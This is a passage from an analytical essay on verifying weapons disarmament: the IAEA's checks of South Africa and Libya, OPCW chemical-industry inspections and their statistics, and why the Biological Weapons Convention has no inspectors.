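All this assumed that the records were genuine. In *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, an oral history from the American government laboratory PNNL, the inspectors describe how they tested that. South Africa would not let the records leave the country but allowed the team to take samples. The FBI and agencies in other countries then dated the paper and ink, and all of them got the right dates. One inspector, who had reconstructed 15 years of operations with a hand calculator, said he recognised the habits of the individual record-keepers and did not think anyone could have faked the records.

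Dating the ink would expose records forged in 1991, but not false entries made in the 1970s and 1980s. Such entries seem unlikely. South Africa was then outside the treaty and no international inspector had a right to visit the plant, so its operators had little reason to deceive one.

The waste took much longer to resolve. Thousands of drums stood on a hill at Pelindaba, where cobras and pythons made it hard to draw a proper random sample. Staff later opened the drums and measured their contents. Kelley (2023), in *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament*, reports that work on some of the highly enriched waste lasted until 2012. The inspectors had put off resolving the gap at the larger plant, which was a lower priority because that plant was designed to make only low-enriched uranium.

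### Checking bombs that no longer existed

On 24 March 1993 de Klerk told parliament that South Africa had built nuclear weapons and dismantled them. Demetrius Perricos, who led the IAEA's team, recalled being relieved by the announcement. He said the country had far more highly enriched uranium than its research reactor could have needed, and the inspectors would otherwise have had to raise the matter themselves. If they had suspicions in 1992, they did not include them in their published report.

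The agency sent teams three more times that year to check the story. South Africa had invited them, though it was not obliged to, since it had built the weapons before it joined the treaty. It let them visit every site they asked to see and interview the people who had run the programme. The only subjects off limits were foreign suppliers and the aircraft and missiles that would have carried the weapons. Suppliers were excluded because South Africa had been under sanctions, and the answers might have led to prosecutions of people and companies still in the country.

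The inspectors first had to establish whether all the bomb uranium had been returned. Armscor's dismantling records were detailed enough to compare with the Atomic Energy Corporation's accounts. From this audit, the inspectors concluded that everything the corporation had supplied for weapons had been returned and was now under safeguards. South Africa had also appointed a physicist, Wynand Mouton, as an independent auditor to oversee the uranium's return. Together with the enrichment balance, the inspectors' audit let them trace the uranium from the plant to the bomb makers and back.

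The inspectors had less evidence for the rest of each weapon. Armscor had kept a "build-history" logbook for every device. *A Technical Retrospective of the Former South African Nuclear Weapon Programme* (Kelley, 2020) explains that Armscor preserved them so that outsiders would have tangible evidence of the programme. The technicians who dismantled the weapons had also made brief handwritten lists of the parts they removed. The inspectors compared the logbooks with the lists, then checked both against the identification numbers on the surviving parts and found that the numbers matched.

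But some of the history could not be checked in this way:

- Nobody had recorded how technicians took apart the first device, which South Africa had built for a possible underground test, or the experimental models.
- Neither organisation had recorded transfers of natural and depleted uranium to the weapons programme, because both regarded it as ordinary metal.
- Officials had destroyed most of the classified documents. De Klerk ordered the final destruction on 17 March 1993, and it was finished on 23 March, the day before his speech.

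The agency nevertheless reported no indication that substantial amounts of natural or depleted uranium were missing. This finding was much weaker than the one for enriched uranium, since nobody could draw up a balance without records of the transfers. It also mattered less, because a country would have to enrich natural uranium before using it as the explosive in a bomb.

The inspectors reconstructed the programme's history from surviving documents and interviews. Former staff briefed them on each phase and on the more advanced weapons that South Africa had planned but never built. Kelley adds that people occasionally discussed the two forbidden subjects in private.

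### Where the participants disagree

Robert Kelley, an American weapons engineer who took part in the visits, was the only IAEA employee cleared to examine the bomb designs. His explanation of why the weapons took so long differs from the IAEA's. The IAEA reported that Armscor finished a prototype in December 1982 but did not complete the first fully qualified weapon until August 1987, largely because of rigorous safety engineering. Kelley says that a dummy test in about 1982 revealed a serious safety defect, and that production stopped while engineers redesigned the mechanism. He dates the first fully finished weapon to June 1988 and says other histories ignore the gap or cover it up.

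The two versions overlap, because fixing a dangerous mechanism is safety engineering, but the official wording makes the delay sound planned. The versions also differ on how many weapons were usable at a given time. South Africa claimed to have made about one device a year in the 1980s, whereas Kelley concludes that it finished most of them in 1988 and 1989. If he is right, inspectors could have accounted for the uranium accurately and still not known how many bombs the country could have used in, say, 1986.

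The participants disagree about who read the weapons papers. Kelley says that he conducted every interview in which South Africans revealed design details, and that a Russian contractor helped with some of the assessment in June. Perricos remembers spending about four days in a vault, cross-checking papers with a Norwegian colleague who could follow the Afrikaans. The head of the agency had given him special permission. Kelley mentions a Norwegian inspector only as someone who translated the gist of some documents. Both men may be right, if Perricos was matching parts while Kelley was studying designs. The inspectors' notes would probably settle the question, but they have disappeared.

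### Burning the papers

The IAEA lost its notes partly through excessive secrecy. It kept all the detailed findings from South Africa in its own offices, so no government had a copy. By 2004 staff could find almost none of the daily records or photographs. Some turned up in 2008, but a file clerk destroyed them the following year. Perricos said that his own notes had gone into the director general's safe and that he did not know what happened to them afterwards.

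South Africa's remaining papers were destroyed on the inspectors' recommendation. The inspectors wanted the country to get rid of any part, photograph or drawing that could reveal important dimensions or the design of the uranium core. A part counted as destroyed only if nobody could measure its critical dimensions, recognise its function or restore it more quickly or cheaply than they could make a new one. South Africa was to keep the archive for three months in case the inspectors had more questions, and then destroy it too. Perricos recalled filling big trucks with the records, taking them into the desert and burning them.

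The inspectors had a good reason to want the records burned. A logbook that lets an inspector match a part to a bomb could also help someone else build one, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty is meant to stop that knowledge from reaching other countries. Perricos admitted that he could not rule out hidden copies, and that people who had worked on the bombs still knew how they fitted together. Burning the records therefore made it harder, but not impossible, to rebuild the programme.

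It also meant that nobody could repeat the check. The African National Congress, which was about to win power, was suspicious of de Klerk's announcement, according to the Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group, and it kept asking questions. The original records would have been the best way to answer them. When the IAEA sent a special mission back to the sites in 2004, its inspectors re-examined equipment and interviewed staff, but they no longer had a full set of records to check the answers against.

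The loss has made Kelley's memory unusually important. He wrote his history 27 years after the visits, and he is the only person who examined the evidence for many technical details. He is well qualified, but readers have to take much of his account on trust. His first lesson for future inspectors is not to destroy evidence before they have analysed it thoroughly.

The IAEA described a destruction process that followed approved procedures and sorted parts by how sensitive they were. Kelley agrees that the workers removed the uranium properly and broke up the weapons beyond reuse, but he calls the treatment of the other parts haphazard. Some heavy metal pieces went into storage, and a drawing related to an advanced bomb design appeared, without explanation, in a sales brochure for a milling machine. The IAEA had a copy of the brochure but lost it with the rest of its files.

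### What the Khan network sold to Libya

Libya's nuclear programme had meanwhile drawn on South African expertise through Abdul Qadeer Khan's supply network. Khan had built Pakistan's enrichment programme with parts from mostly European suppliers and technology he stole from the Netherlands in the 1970s for gas centrifuges, which enrich uranium by spinning it as a gas at very high speed. Once Pakistan could make its own centrifuges, Khan used the network to sell the technology to other countries. A South African company that had been involved in nuclear weapons work built the system for feeding uranium gas into Libya's planned enrichment plant. In 1993 Armscor's former bomb factory was pressing magnets of a size and strength used in centrifuges, and Kelley thinks this may have helped Khan.

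Libya had acquired thousands of centrifuge components, machine tools for making more, and a cylinder of the uranium gas. Kelley says the cylinder came from North Korea and contained Pakistani uranium. In October 2003 Britain and other countries intercepted a large shipment of parts on its way to Libya. In December Libya publicly gave up the programme and revealed that it also had a complete set of drawings for a nuclear weapon. Western intelligence agencies had known about its dealings with Khan, but not about the drawings.

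The network had exposed a weakness in safeguards based on tracking nuclear material. Scomi, a precision engineering company in Malaysia, made many of the centrifuge parts. Malaysia had no known nuclear programme and the work involved no uranium, so inspectors had no reason to visit the factory. The parts were ordinary metal and left the country under false export papers that described them as general machine components. A customs officer would have had to recognise a centrifuge part to notice anything wrong.

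False papers also made it harder to check Libya's account against evidence from its suppliers. Inspectors would normally compare the buyer's orders with the seller's invoices and the shipping documents. But the export documents misdescribed the goods, and Libya refused to hand over its government orders and financial records. Inspectors therefore relied heavily on the seized shipments and on information from Britain and the United States.

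It is unclear what Libya could have done with its purchases. Kelley calls the programme failing and says that Libya had a cache of weapon documents but no system for using them. He and a colleague found no work on a weapon, and the explosives sites they saw would have suited a programme whose staff were only beginning to learn. This fits the evidence from other countries that a donated design saves less work than its recipient hopes. But Libya gave up while equipment was still arriving, so its lack of progress does not show how it would have fared with another ten years.

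### One day with the drawings

Only two inspectors, Kelley and a French engineer, looked into the weapons side of Libya's programme, and they spent about 30 person-days in the field. They had one day to study the drawings before handing them over. The Libyans said they had never looked at the drawings or made any plans based on them.

Because the inspectors could not test that claim directly, they worked out which tools, explosives and workshops a country would need to make the parts in the drawings, and then looked for them. They chose about 20 sites with the Libyan science board that had run the programme, including universities, explosives plants and missile factories. The board agreed to every visit. At the missile factories, the inspectors found vacuum furnaces that Libya could have adapted to melt uranium, but had not.

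This was a sensible way to search for weapons work that might have involved no nuclear material, but Libya provided the drivers and helped choose the sites, so surprise visits were virtually impossible. Everything Libya declared was within about 100 kilometres of Tripoli. The inspectors heard rumours of North Koreans at al-Kufrah, in the far south-east, but these caused little concern. No government had briefed the two inspectors on the Libyan programme, so they had little other information.

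The IAEA later dropped the missile factories from its regular inspections because they handled no nuclear material. Kelley thinks this was a mistake because the agency gave up access that it would struggle to regain and stopped watching some of the few machines in Libya that could have contributed to a bomb.

Secrecy rules also forbade the inspectors from confirming or denying that the design was accurate. They reported only that the drawings showed an arrangement of metal and explosives consistent with a type of nuclear weapon, and that the agency could not calculate whether the design would work.

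### Who was in charge in Libya

Britain and the United States had strong claims to lead the work in Libya. They had supplied the information that exposed the shipments, and they could remove the equipment and store the drawings safely. The IAEA had a legal claim, because Libya had broken its safeguards agreement by failing to declare nuclear material, and the agency was responsible for investigating the breach. Western governments pressed it to investigate aggressively. Some also wanted the inspections to look international, and not like the work of one or two countries hostile to Libya.

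IAEA inspectors assessed Libya's programme, while the United States removed the centrifuge equipment and the cylinder of uranium gas. Research reactor fuel went back to Russia. The drawings were the most sensitive material. The IAEA's director general at first wanted the inspectors to destroy them in Libya, but he recognised that they were legal evidence and agreed to let a nuclear weapon state keep them. They went to secure stores in the United States and Britain, but formally remain IAEA property.

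Kelley supports that decision because the agency had no safe place for such papers. But his account also suggests that the United States held the power. He and his colleague were in the American ambassador's office in Vienna, with John Bolton, a senior US official, when they were told to hand over the drawings.

Handing the papers over was better than burning them because experts could study them again. The handover did not prove that they were the only copies, and Kelley considers that impossible to know. The IAEA moved Libya to routine safeguards in September 2008, but Kelley complains that nobody published a clear final account of the affair and that this encouraged speculation.

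### What measurements, records and people each settled

In South Africa, inspectors measured how much enriched uranium existed in 1991 and how enriched it was. They could not work out from these measurements how much the country had ever made, because the waste figures were too poor. Only the old operating records could show that, and only records could show that all the uranium used in the bombs had been returned. Swabs and soil samples added almost nothing. They once revealed highly enriched uranium at a firing site, but inspectors traced it to contamination from a workshop that had handled both natural and enriched metal.

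Inspectors had much less to measure in Libya. Samples revealed no unknown activity, but centrifuge parts and drawings contain no uranium, so even a perfect material balance would not have revealed them.

South African engineers explained why a plant had stopped or where uranium had collected in the pipes, and without their help the gap in the uranium balance would have remained much larger. In Libya, watching officials together helped Kelley and his colleague see that the missile and nuclear programmes were largely separate. The heads of the two programmes were competing for money and disliked each other, and some nuclear officials left meetings when the missile staff were there.

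Inspectors could verify that South Africa's uranium was back under safeguards without finding all the roughly 400 people who had worked on the bombs. But verifying the uranium did not stop former staff and suppliers from selling what they knew. The inspectors were also short of expertise. In 1993 the IAEA had one employee cleared to judge a bomb design, and in Libya it had two.

In both countries, inspectors relied on governments that wanted to be believed, though not to the same extent. Even without de Klerk's confession, the inspectors could probably have vouched for most of South Africa's enriched uranium, because they had already measured it and begun checking the production records. But they would not have had the logbooks, the test shafts or an explanation. They had the production records only because the corporation had kept them for longer than the rules required. Three officials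 involved, von Baeckmann, Dillon and Perricos, stressed how much the work had depended on South African help with access to closed plants and old archives.

South Africa also continued to co-operate. It gave the IAEA a standing invitation to visit any site connected with the old programme, and in 2010 the agency formally concluded that all the country's nuclear material was in peaceful use. Libya stopped helping soon after the United States and Britain declared that great progress had been made and sanctions were lifted.

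Inspectors cannot easily object when this happens. *Detect, Dismantle, and Disarm*, a study of four such cases, argues that the inspected state gains power because ending a weapons programme is so important that the IAEA and leading governments do not want to abandon an effort that may succeed. Libya fits that pattern, since it refused to hand over its financial papers and the inspectors carried on without them. Kelley believes the Libyans were hiding corruption, not weapons work. He may well be right, but Libya withheld the papers that could have confirmed it.

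## How chemical inspections cover an industry found everywhere

Libya gave up its chemical weapons in the same December 2003 announcement that ended its nuclear programme. It had made mustard gas at Rabta, south of Tripoli, in a factory passed off as a pharmaceutical plant. After Libya joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, the other members let it convert the factory to make medicines.

The diplomats who negotiated the convention in Geneva in the 1980s and early 1990s knew that a government could misuse thousands of ordinary factories in this way. Many of the dangerous chemicals also had everyday uses. Phosgene killed more soldiers than any other gas in the First World War, and manufacturers now use it in enormous quantities to make plastics. The negotiators could not ban the chemicals without closing whole industries, and there were too many trained chemists to watch.

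### Banned purposes and listed chemicals

The Chemical Weapons Convention defines its ban by purpose, so the same substance can be legal for one use and illegal for another. Police may use CS, a tear gas, against rioters, but armies may not use it as a method of warfare. According to the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026), samples from battlefields in Ukraine contained CS.

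Inspectors cannot tell from a ban on purposes where to go, so the convention has three lists of chemicals, called schedules, and a fourth category for other plants that make carbon-based chemicals. The amounts in the table are per year.

| Category | Examples | A site must declare | Inspectors may visit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1: weapons agents and close precursors with little peaceful use | Sarin, mustard gas, ricin | Any production, except by research or medical laboratories making under 100 grams | Every declared facility |
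| Schedule 2: precursors and a few toxic chemicals with limited commercial use | Thiodiglycol, used in inks and dyes | 1 tonne of a precursor; 1 kg or 100 kg of the toxic chemicals | Above ten times the declaration threshold |
| Schedule 3: chemicals that industry makes in bulk | Phosgene, hydrogen cyanide | 30 tonnes | Above 200 tonnes |
| Other chemical production facilities | Makers of most other carbon-based chemicals | 200 tonnes in total, or 30 tonnes of one chemical containing phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine | Above 200 tonnes in either case |

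The thresholds rise as peaceful uses become more common. A country may hold no more than one tonne of Schedule 1 chemicals in total, whereas a phosgene plant can make 29 tonnes a year without having to declare it. The fourth category singles out phosphorus, sulphur and fluorine because the classic nerve and mustard agents contain at least one of them. Oil refineries and other sites that make only hydrocarbons or explosives are exempt.

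The schedules determine who has to file a declaration, not what counts as a weapon. Chlorine is on none of them, because so many industries and waterworks use it, but the Syrian forces who dropped it on people still broke the convention. Conversely, a laboratory can legally make a small amount of sarin to test gas masks.

### One plant, from declaration to report

Suppose a company makes 40 tonnes of thiodiglycol a year for ink manufacturers. Thiodiglycol is in Schedule 2 because it is also a precursor of mustard gas. The company reports to its government's national authority. In Britain, this authority is part of the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero, according to the department's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act*. The national authority sends the OPCW figures for the past year by the end of March and plans for the next year by early November.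 These cover where the plant is, how much it made, used and exported, and for what purposes, but do not include a list of its chemists.

At 40 tonnes, the plant is well above the ten-tonne threshold for inspection. On the first visit, inspectors assess the risk the plant poses and start drafting a facility agreement, which sets the practical rules for later visits. After that, they can return up to twice a year, with at least 48 hours' notice.

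The inspectors get a briefing of up to three hours and then have up to four days on site. They need to establish that the plant is not making Schedule 1 chemicals, that its output matches the declaration and that no thiodiglycol has gone missing. If the company began the year with 4 tonnes, made 40 and sold 41, its tanks should hold 3. The convention has no equivalent of the nuclear inspectors' "significant quantity", so the team has to judge whether a 200-kilogram gap is worth pursuing.

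Inspectors can also ask for samples and watch the plant's staff take them. The team's instruments compare each sample with a library of relevant chemicals, and the software can hide any other results so inspectors do not learn the company's recipes.

If a plant's records show that one reactor stood idle for two weeks in May, an inspector can ask the shift supervisor why, with an official from the national authority in the room. If the supervisor says that a valve failed, the inspector can check the maintenance log. But if the inspector asks about the supervisor's work in a previous job, the official may object that the question is irrelevant. The team leader can still put the question to the government in writing and record any refusal in the team's report. An interview under these rules can explain a gap in the records, but is unlikely to reveal much about where a chemist's skills came from.

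The team has ten days to write a factual report. The government can add comments, and the final version must reach the OPCW's director-general within 30 days of the inspection. The inspectors do not rule on whether a government has broken the treaty. In *Compliance Management under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, Trapp (2019), a chemist who advised the treaty's negotiators and later worked at the OPCW, explains that judging compliance is a political process centred on the Executive Council, a committee of 41 member governments. He adds that the negotiators never fully settled how far each government could reach its own verdict.

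Plants that make Schedule 3 chemicals and those in the fourth category get a lighter check, with five days' notice and a visit of no more than 24 hours. Inspectors see the records only if the government agrees that this would help. A plant that had already made nerve agents would have trouble removing every trace in five days, but if its owners planned to start making them only after the visit, inspectors would find no traces.

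### The chance of a visit

About 5,000 plants worldwide are large enough to be inspected, and more than 4,000 of them are in the fourth category. The OPCW visits only a small fraction each year. A table of past inspections in its budget for 2024 and 2025 shows how far the number fell during the pandemic (OPCW, 2023).

| Category | 2018 and 2019 (each year) | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2024 and 2025 (plan for each year) |
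|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | 11 | 7 | 13 | 11 | 11 |
| Schedule 2 | 42 | 16 | 22 | 49 | 49 |
| Schedule 3 | 19 | 4 | 7 | 10 | 10 |
| Other plants | 169 | 55 | 38 | 110 | 130 |
| Total | 241 | 82 | 80 | 180 | 200 |

Member states described the level of 200 inspections as temporary and expected to return to 241 in 2026, but the OPCW (2025) approved 210 for 2026 and postponed the return to 241 until 2027. India (2025) insisted that 241 would restore the earlier level and should not count as an increase.

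If the OPCW chose *n* of *N* plants at random each year, the chance that it would visit a particular plant within *k* years would be:

*chance of at least one visit = 1 − (1 − n/N)^k*

With 200 inspections a year among 5,000 plants, a given plant has a 4% chance of being inspected in any one year. Its chance of going ten years without an inspection is 0.96^10, or about 66%, so its chance of being inspected within ten years is about 34%.

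| Inspections a year | Within 1 year | Within 5 years | Within 10 years | Within 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 (as in 2021) | 1.6% | 8% | 15% | 28% |
| 200 | 4.0% | 18% | 34% | 56% |
| 210 | 4.2% | 19% | 35% | 58% |
| 241 | 4.8% | 22% | 39% | 63% |

The difference between 200 and 241 inspections a year is smaller than the diplomatic argument might suggest. The calculated chances are also only chances of a visit, and inspectors might not notice anything wrong. If they detected cheating half the time, the chance of being caught over ten years, at 200 inspections a year, would be about 18%. A plant that its government never declared would not receive routine visits at all.

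The OPCW visits Schedule 2 plants according to risk, taking into account the chemical, the type of plant and the results of earlier inspections. If about 200 of these plants are open to inspection, 49 visits a year means each is visited roughly once every four years on average. When the yearly total for all types of plant fell from 241 visits to 200, visits to Schedule 2 plants rose by seven, while visits to Schedule 3 plants fell by nine and visits to other plants fell by 39.

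A computer chooses which Schedule 3 and other plants to inspect through a weighted random draw. The weights reflect geographical spread and what the OPCW knows about each site. Suppose that 1,000 of 4,000 plants have equipment that would suit weapons production, and each gets three times the weight of an ordinary plant. With 130 visits a year, a plant with such equipment has about a 6.5% chance of a visit and an ordinary one about 2.2%. Over ten years, those chances rise to 49% and 20%. With equal weights, every plant would have a 28% chance over the same period.

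The convention also limits the number of these visits one country can receive in a year to three plus 5% of its declared sites in the two categories, with a maximum of 20. A country with 20 sites could have four visits, or one for every five sites. A country with 1,000 sites could have only 20, so its average plant would have at most a 2% chance of a visit each year and an 18% chance over ten years. The limit is fair to governments, because no country has to host a hundred inspections, but it makes cheating harder to detect in a country with a large chemical industry.

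Travel costs alone do not explain why the OPCW inspects so few plants. It expected to spend about €3.3 million, or about 4% of its budget, on travel, interpreters and similar costs for the 200 inspections of 2024. Another 41 inspections, at the average cost of visiting a fourth-category plant, would have added about €530,000, not counting the inspectors' salaries.

The OPCW completed all 200 inspections in 2025, in 39 countries, and had done 45 more by March 2026, slightly ahead of the pace needed for 210. But the director-general warned that worsening security and rising travel costs might make the full plan impossible. Deutsch (2026), in *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis*, reports that by late November the organisation was missing a quarter of its annual budget, largely because the United States had not paid in full. The new director-general told staff that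 operational activities would pause in December, which would presumably delay any remaining industry inspections.

### What the chemical industry asked for

Chemical companies had good reason to fear the convention, since foreign inspectors would enter their plants and might learn trade secrets. They also had a reputation to repair, because Western suppliers had helped equip Iraq's chemical weapons programme. Industry associations therefore sent experts to advise the negotiators, and several governments ran trial inspections at working factories. At a conference in Canberra in 1989, industry representatives from many countries publicly backed a ban.

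Chemical companies wanted inspections to be short, predictable and limited to what was relevant, with their secrets protected, and they got most of this. Time limits keep inspections brief, and thresholds exempt many small firms. A separate annex obliges the OPCW to protect confidential information, and a plant can withhold data unrelated to the convention. Inspections of the fourth category of plants did not begin until three years after the convention took effect.

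Chemical companies did not get an exemption from challenge inspections, which can reach even a site that has never handled a listed chemical. But by the time the US Senate debated the convention in 1997, the main American trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, was lobbying for it. Countries that joined would soon have to stop trading Schedule 2 chemicals with those that had not, and the association estimated that staying out could cost American companies up to $600 million a year in sales.

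This support mattered because inspectors depend on companies for their figures, which a hostile industry could have made much harder to get. It also meant that the companies the OPCW inspects helped design its inspection system. Their involvement does not make the limits on inspections unreasonable, but a government that intended to cheat would have asked for many of the same limits.

### The inspection nobody has requested

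The negotiators added challenge inspections for sites that a government has left out of its declaration. To request one, a member names the site and submits its evidence. The Executive Council then has 12 hours to stop the inspection if it considers the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention. Stopping it takes the votes of three-quarters of the council, or 31 of its 41 members, as Trapp notes. Otherwise, the inspection goes ahead.

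The inspected government gets at least 12 hours' notice before inspectors arrive in the country. It can negotiate the site's boundary, cover sensitive equipment and lock away papers, but it must let the inspectors inside the boundary within 108 hours of their arrival. It could therefore have about five days to clean up, although it must keep a record of vehicles leaving the site until the inspectors can watch the exits.

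No member has ever asked for a challenge inspection. Governments have seldom explained why in public, so the reasons are partly guesswork, but one is probably the risk of finding nothing. If a government is 80% sure that a site is making nerve agent, and expects inspectors to find proof at half of all guilty sites, there is a 60% chance that they will find none. The government should then still think there is about a 67% chance that the site is guilty, but the accused would say that inspectors had cleared it. The accuser might also have to reveal how it got its information, and the accused could demand an inspection in return.

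Governments also have gentler options than a challenge inspection. They can ask each other for explanations, directly or through the council, and a country that has been attacked can invite inspectors to its own territory. Ukraine has done so, and inspectors found CS during the three resulting visits without having to enter Russia. When Syria's declaration of its chemical weapons turned out to be false, the OPCW sent special teams to question officials and take samples, and no one requested a challenge inspection. Each time governments use another option, a challenge inspection becomes a more dramatic step, which may help explain why none has happened.

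In March 2026 the OPCW's director-general told the council that allegations of chemical weapons use in Sudan were of serious concern, but that the organisation's staff had no authority to act on their own initiative. In practice, the right to inspect any site belongs to governments, which have not used it in nearly thirty years.

### New agents and small plants

Critics complain that the schedules are out of date. Vil Mirzayanov had revealed the existence of the Soviet Novichok nerve agents by 1992, but members did not add them to Schedule 1 until 2019, the year after one killed Dawn Sturgess. It was the first change to the schedules since the convention took effect. Governments had a good reason to hesitate, because other people can learn what to make from a list that identifies a secret nerve agent.

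The poisoning of Alexei Navalny raised the problem again. In February 2026 five European governments told the OPCW that their investigations had found epibatidine in samples from his remains. The substance comes from a South American frog, and chemists looking for new painkillers have also made it in laboratories since the 1990s. The director-general called it more toxic than the nerve agent VX, which is in Schedule 1. Epibatidine is in no schedule, but the director-general said that using any toxic chemical to kill is a chemical weapons offence, whether the chemical is natural or synthetic.

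This settles the legal question, but a practical problem remains because nobody has to declare epibatidine. Adding it to Schedule 1 might not help much, because research laboratories that make less than 100 grams of Schedule 1 chemicals a year are exempt from declaration, and an assassin needs far less than that.

A more serious gap for weapons production is that small batch plants, which make different products in turn in the same equipment, can fall below the thresholds for declaration. A drug-ingredient plant might make twenty chemicals in a year, five tonnes of each. Its total of 100 tonnes is below the threshold for the fourth category, and no single chemical reaches 30 tonnes, so it has nothing to declare. The same reactors might be able to make several tonnes of nerve agent. Aum Shinrikyo's attack on the Tokyo subway used only a few litres of sarin. The thresholds made more sense for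 the Cold War arsenals of thousands of tonnes that the negotiators had in mind.

The OPCW has responded partly by making it more likely to select plants whose equipment is better suited to making chemical weapons. It has also begun using an AI system to scan scientific papers, patents and news, mainly to find technology that inspectors could use. Neither measure brings an undeclared plant into routine inspections. Members could lower the thresholds for declaration, but that would add thousands of plants, and at the present rate of inspection each plant would be less likely to be visited. The same 200 visits would be better used if more of them went to flexible plants, even if fewer went to large plants that make a single product.

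### Watching chemicals or chemists

Most of these arrangements are needed because the chemicals have civilian uses, however few people can make weapons from them. Even if only 500 people in the world knew how to make a nerve agent, plastics manufacturers would still need phosgene, and an inspector who found a tank of it would still have to ask what it was for. Governments would therefore still need a ban based on purpose, and thresholds to keep the OPCW from being overwhelmed by declarations about harmless businesses.

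Inspectors choose plants at random partly because skill has also spread. The world has thousands of plants because it buys a lot of chemicals, but companies can build them in so many countries only because they can hire competent people there. If few people had the skills, the industry would be concentrated in fewer places, and inspectors could visit each one more often.

The clearest response to widespread expertise is Article VII, which obliges every member to make the banned activities a crime for anyone on its territory and for its own citizens abroad. A treaty that bound only governments would not have covered a private group like Aum Shinrikyo. The OPCW's 103 inspectors cannot search every rented laboratory for such groups, so police and customs officers have to look for them. In March 2026 the OPCW's director-general counted national enforcement among the most effective preventive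 measures.

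## Why the ban on biological weapons has no inspectors

The OPCW has too few inspectors to search every laboratory, and the Biological Weapons Convention has none. Governments signed the convention in April 1972, two decades before they finished the chemical treaty. The diplomats who wrote it left out inspections for several reasons, and the number of trained microbiologists was not a prominent one.

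### Why nobody insisted on inspections

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of chemical and biological weapons in war, but not their possession. In 1968 Britain proposed dealing with biological weapons first, because armies still valued chemical ones and were unlikely to give them up soon. The British accepted that verification in the usual sense was impossible. Their draft treaty of 1969 instead gave the UN Secretary-General the more modest right to investigate complaints that someone had used the weapons.

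The idea gained force on 25 November 1969, when President Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons and limit its research to defence. He said the weapons had "massive, unpredictable and potentially uncontrollable consequences". Germs take days to make anyone ill, the wind may carry them the wrong way, and the United States already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. Officials also worried that poorer countries would learn from American research how to make a cheap weapon of mass destruction. They used this argument about the spread of know-how to support a ban, not to explain why the ban could do without inspectors.

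Doubts about biological weapons concerned their military usefulness more than their power to kill. American trials over the Pacific in the 1960s had suggested that an aircraft could spread germs across a very large area. But a government that shared Nixon's doubts about the weapons' usefulness had little reason to insist on inspections, since a country that cheated would gain only a weapon that nobody seemed to need.

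The Soviet Union would not have agreed to inspections anyway. Its leaders regarded foreign inspectors as spies, and the 1963 nuclear test ban had left out underground tests because of disagreement about inspections. The Non-Proliferation Treaty exempted the five nuclear powers from safeguards, so the Soviet Union could support inspections without having to admit inspectors. Under a biological treaty with the same rules for every member, inspectors would have gone to Soviet laboratories too.

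Negotiators also doubted that an inspector could tell a weapons laboratory from a medical one, especially as nobody in 1972 could read a germ's DNA to check whether someone had altered it. This doubt made it easier for other governments to accept the Soviet refusal of inspections, but that refusal alone would have kept inspectors out of the treaty.

In August 1971 the two superpowers put forward identical drafts, which left out the investigations by the Secretary-General that Britain had proposed. A member that suspected a violation could complain to the Security Council, where both superpowers had a veto. Members had nine months after the treaty took effect to destroy their stocks or convert them to peaceful use, and nobody would check that they had done so.

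### The programme inside the institutes

Within about two years of signing the ban, the Soviet Union set up Biopreparat, the nominally civilian branch of its biological weapons programme. Some Soviet officials reportedly thought Nixon's renunciation was a trick. Biopreparat's institutes also worked on vaccines and medicines, which gave them a legitimate reason to own fermenters and collections of dangerous germs.

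An accident in April 1979 gave outsiders an early warning, when a military site in the city of Sverdlovsk released anthrax that killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed infected meat, and told the United States the same when it asked. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had advised the American government before Nixon's decision, at first found the story plausible. In 1992 and 1993 his team interviewed the victims' families in Sverdlovsk and mapped where each victim had been in the days before falling ill. Most had been in a narrow strip downwind of the military site. This largely settled where the anthrax had come from, but fourteen years after the accident, and the team could do the work only because the Soviet Union had collapsed.

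Western governments knew about some of the military sites but had largely missed the civilian network. In 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain during a trip to Paris and told British intelligence that the network was developing weapons, including antibiotic-resistant plague bacteria. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's former deputy head, moved to the United States in 1992 and confirmed much of this account. No arrangement under the treaty had exposed any of this work in nearly twenty years.

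### Three years of visits

Britain and the United States privately confronted the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, and in January 1991 a joint team visited four Biopreparat sites. David Kelly, a British microbiologist on the team, later described the visits. At Obolensk, near Moscow, officials cited quarantine rules to keep the team out of the plague laboratories and argued with them over access to a chamber for testing explosive devices. At Koltsovo, in Siberia, technical staff admitted that the institute was studying smallpox, but senior officials then contradicted them. The World Health Organization allowed smallpox research at only two other places.

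The visitors left convinced that they had seen a weapons programme. But they already had Pasechnik's information, so they knew which buildings mattered and what to ask. A team without it might have accepted the quarantine story.

Soviet specialists made a return visit to American sites in December 1991. Alibek, who was among them, later wrote that the derelict weapons plants had convinced him that the United States had stopped its biological weapons work. Experts on both sides could evidently learn more from a visit than the negotiators of 1972 had expected, although it is easier to recognise a plant that has stood empty for twenty years than one where staff are hiding weapons work.

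In 1992 President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the programme had existed and ordered an end to it. That September, Russia, Britain and the United States agreed on further visits to any non-military biological site, during which visitors could take samples, interview staff and make recordings. Visits to military sites were to follow once the three governments had agreed on rules.

American and British teams visited several more Russian sites in 1993 and 1994, while Russian teams visited Western ones, including plants owned by the drug company Pfizer. Russia insisted on equal treatment and wanted to discuss Western activities as much as its own, and the American drug industry came to dislike the idea of inspections even more. By the mid-1990s the visits had stopped, and Western teams had still not inspected the Russian military laboratories where much of the biological weapons programme had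 begun.

### Twenty-one measures

Iraq's biological weapons programme had meanwhile given governments another reason to reconsider the treaty. *Back to the Future for Verification in the Biological Disarmament Regime?* (Revill, Borrie and Lennane, 2022) describes how the treaty's members then tried to repair it. In 1991 they set up a group of government experts, known as VEREX, to examine possible verification measures from a purely scientific and technical standpoint. The group reported on 21 measures in September 1993.

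Five of the measures relied on people in some way.

| Measure | How it used people |
|---|---|
| Interviewing | Staff would explain their work, and inspectors could compare the answers with records and equipment |
| Medical examination | Blood tests or health records could show that staff had met, or had been vaccinated against, a germ the site had not declared |
| Exchange visits | Scientists would work in one another's laboratories and see what went on there |
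| Surveillance of publications | Analysts would follow what scientists published and notice if they stopped |
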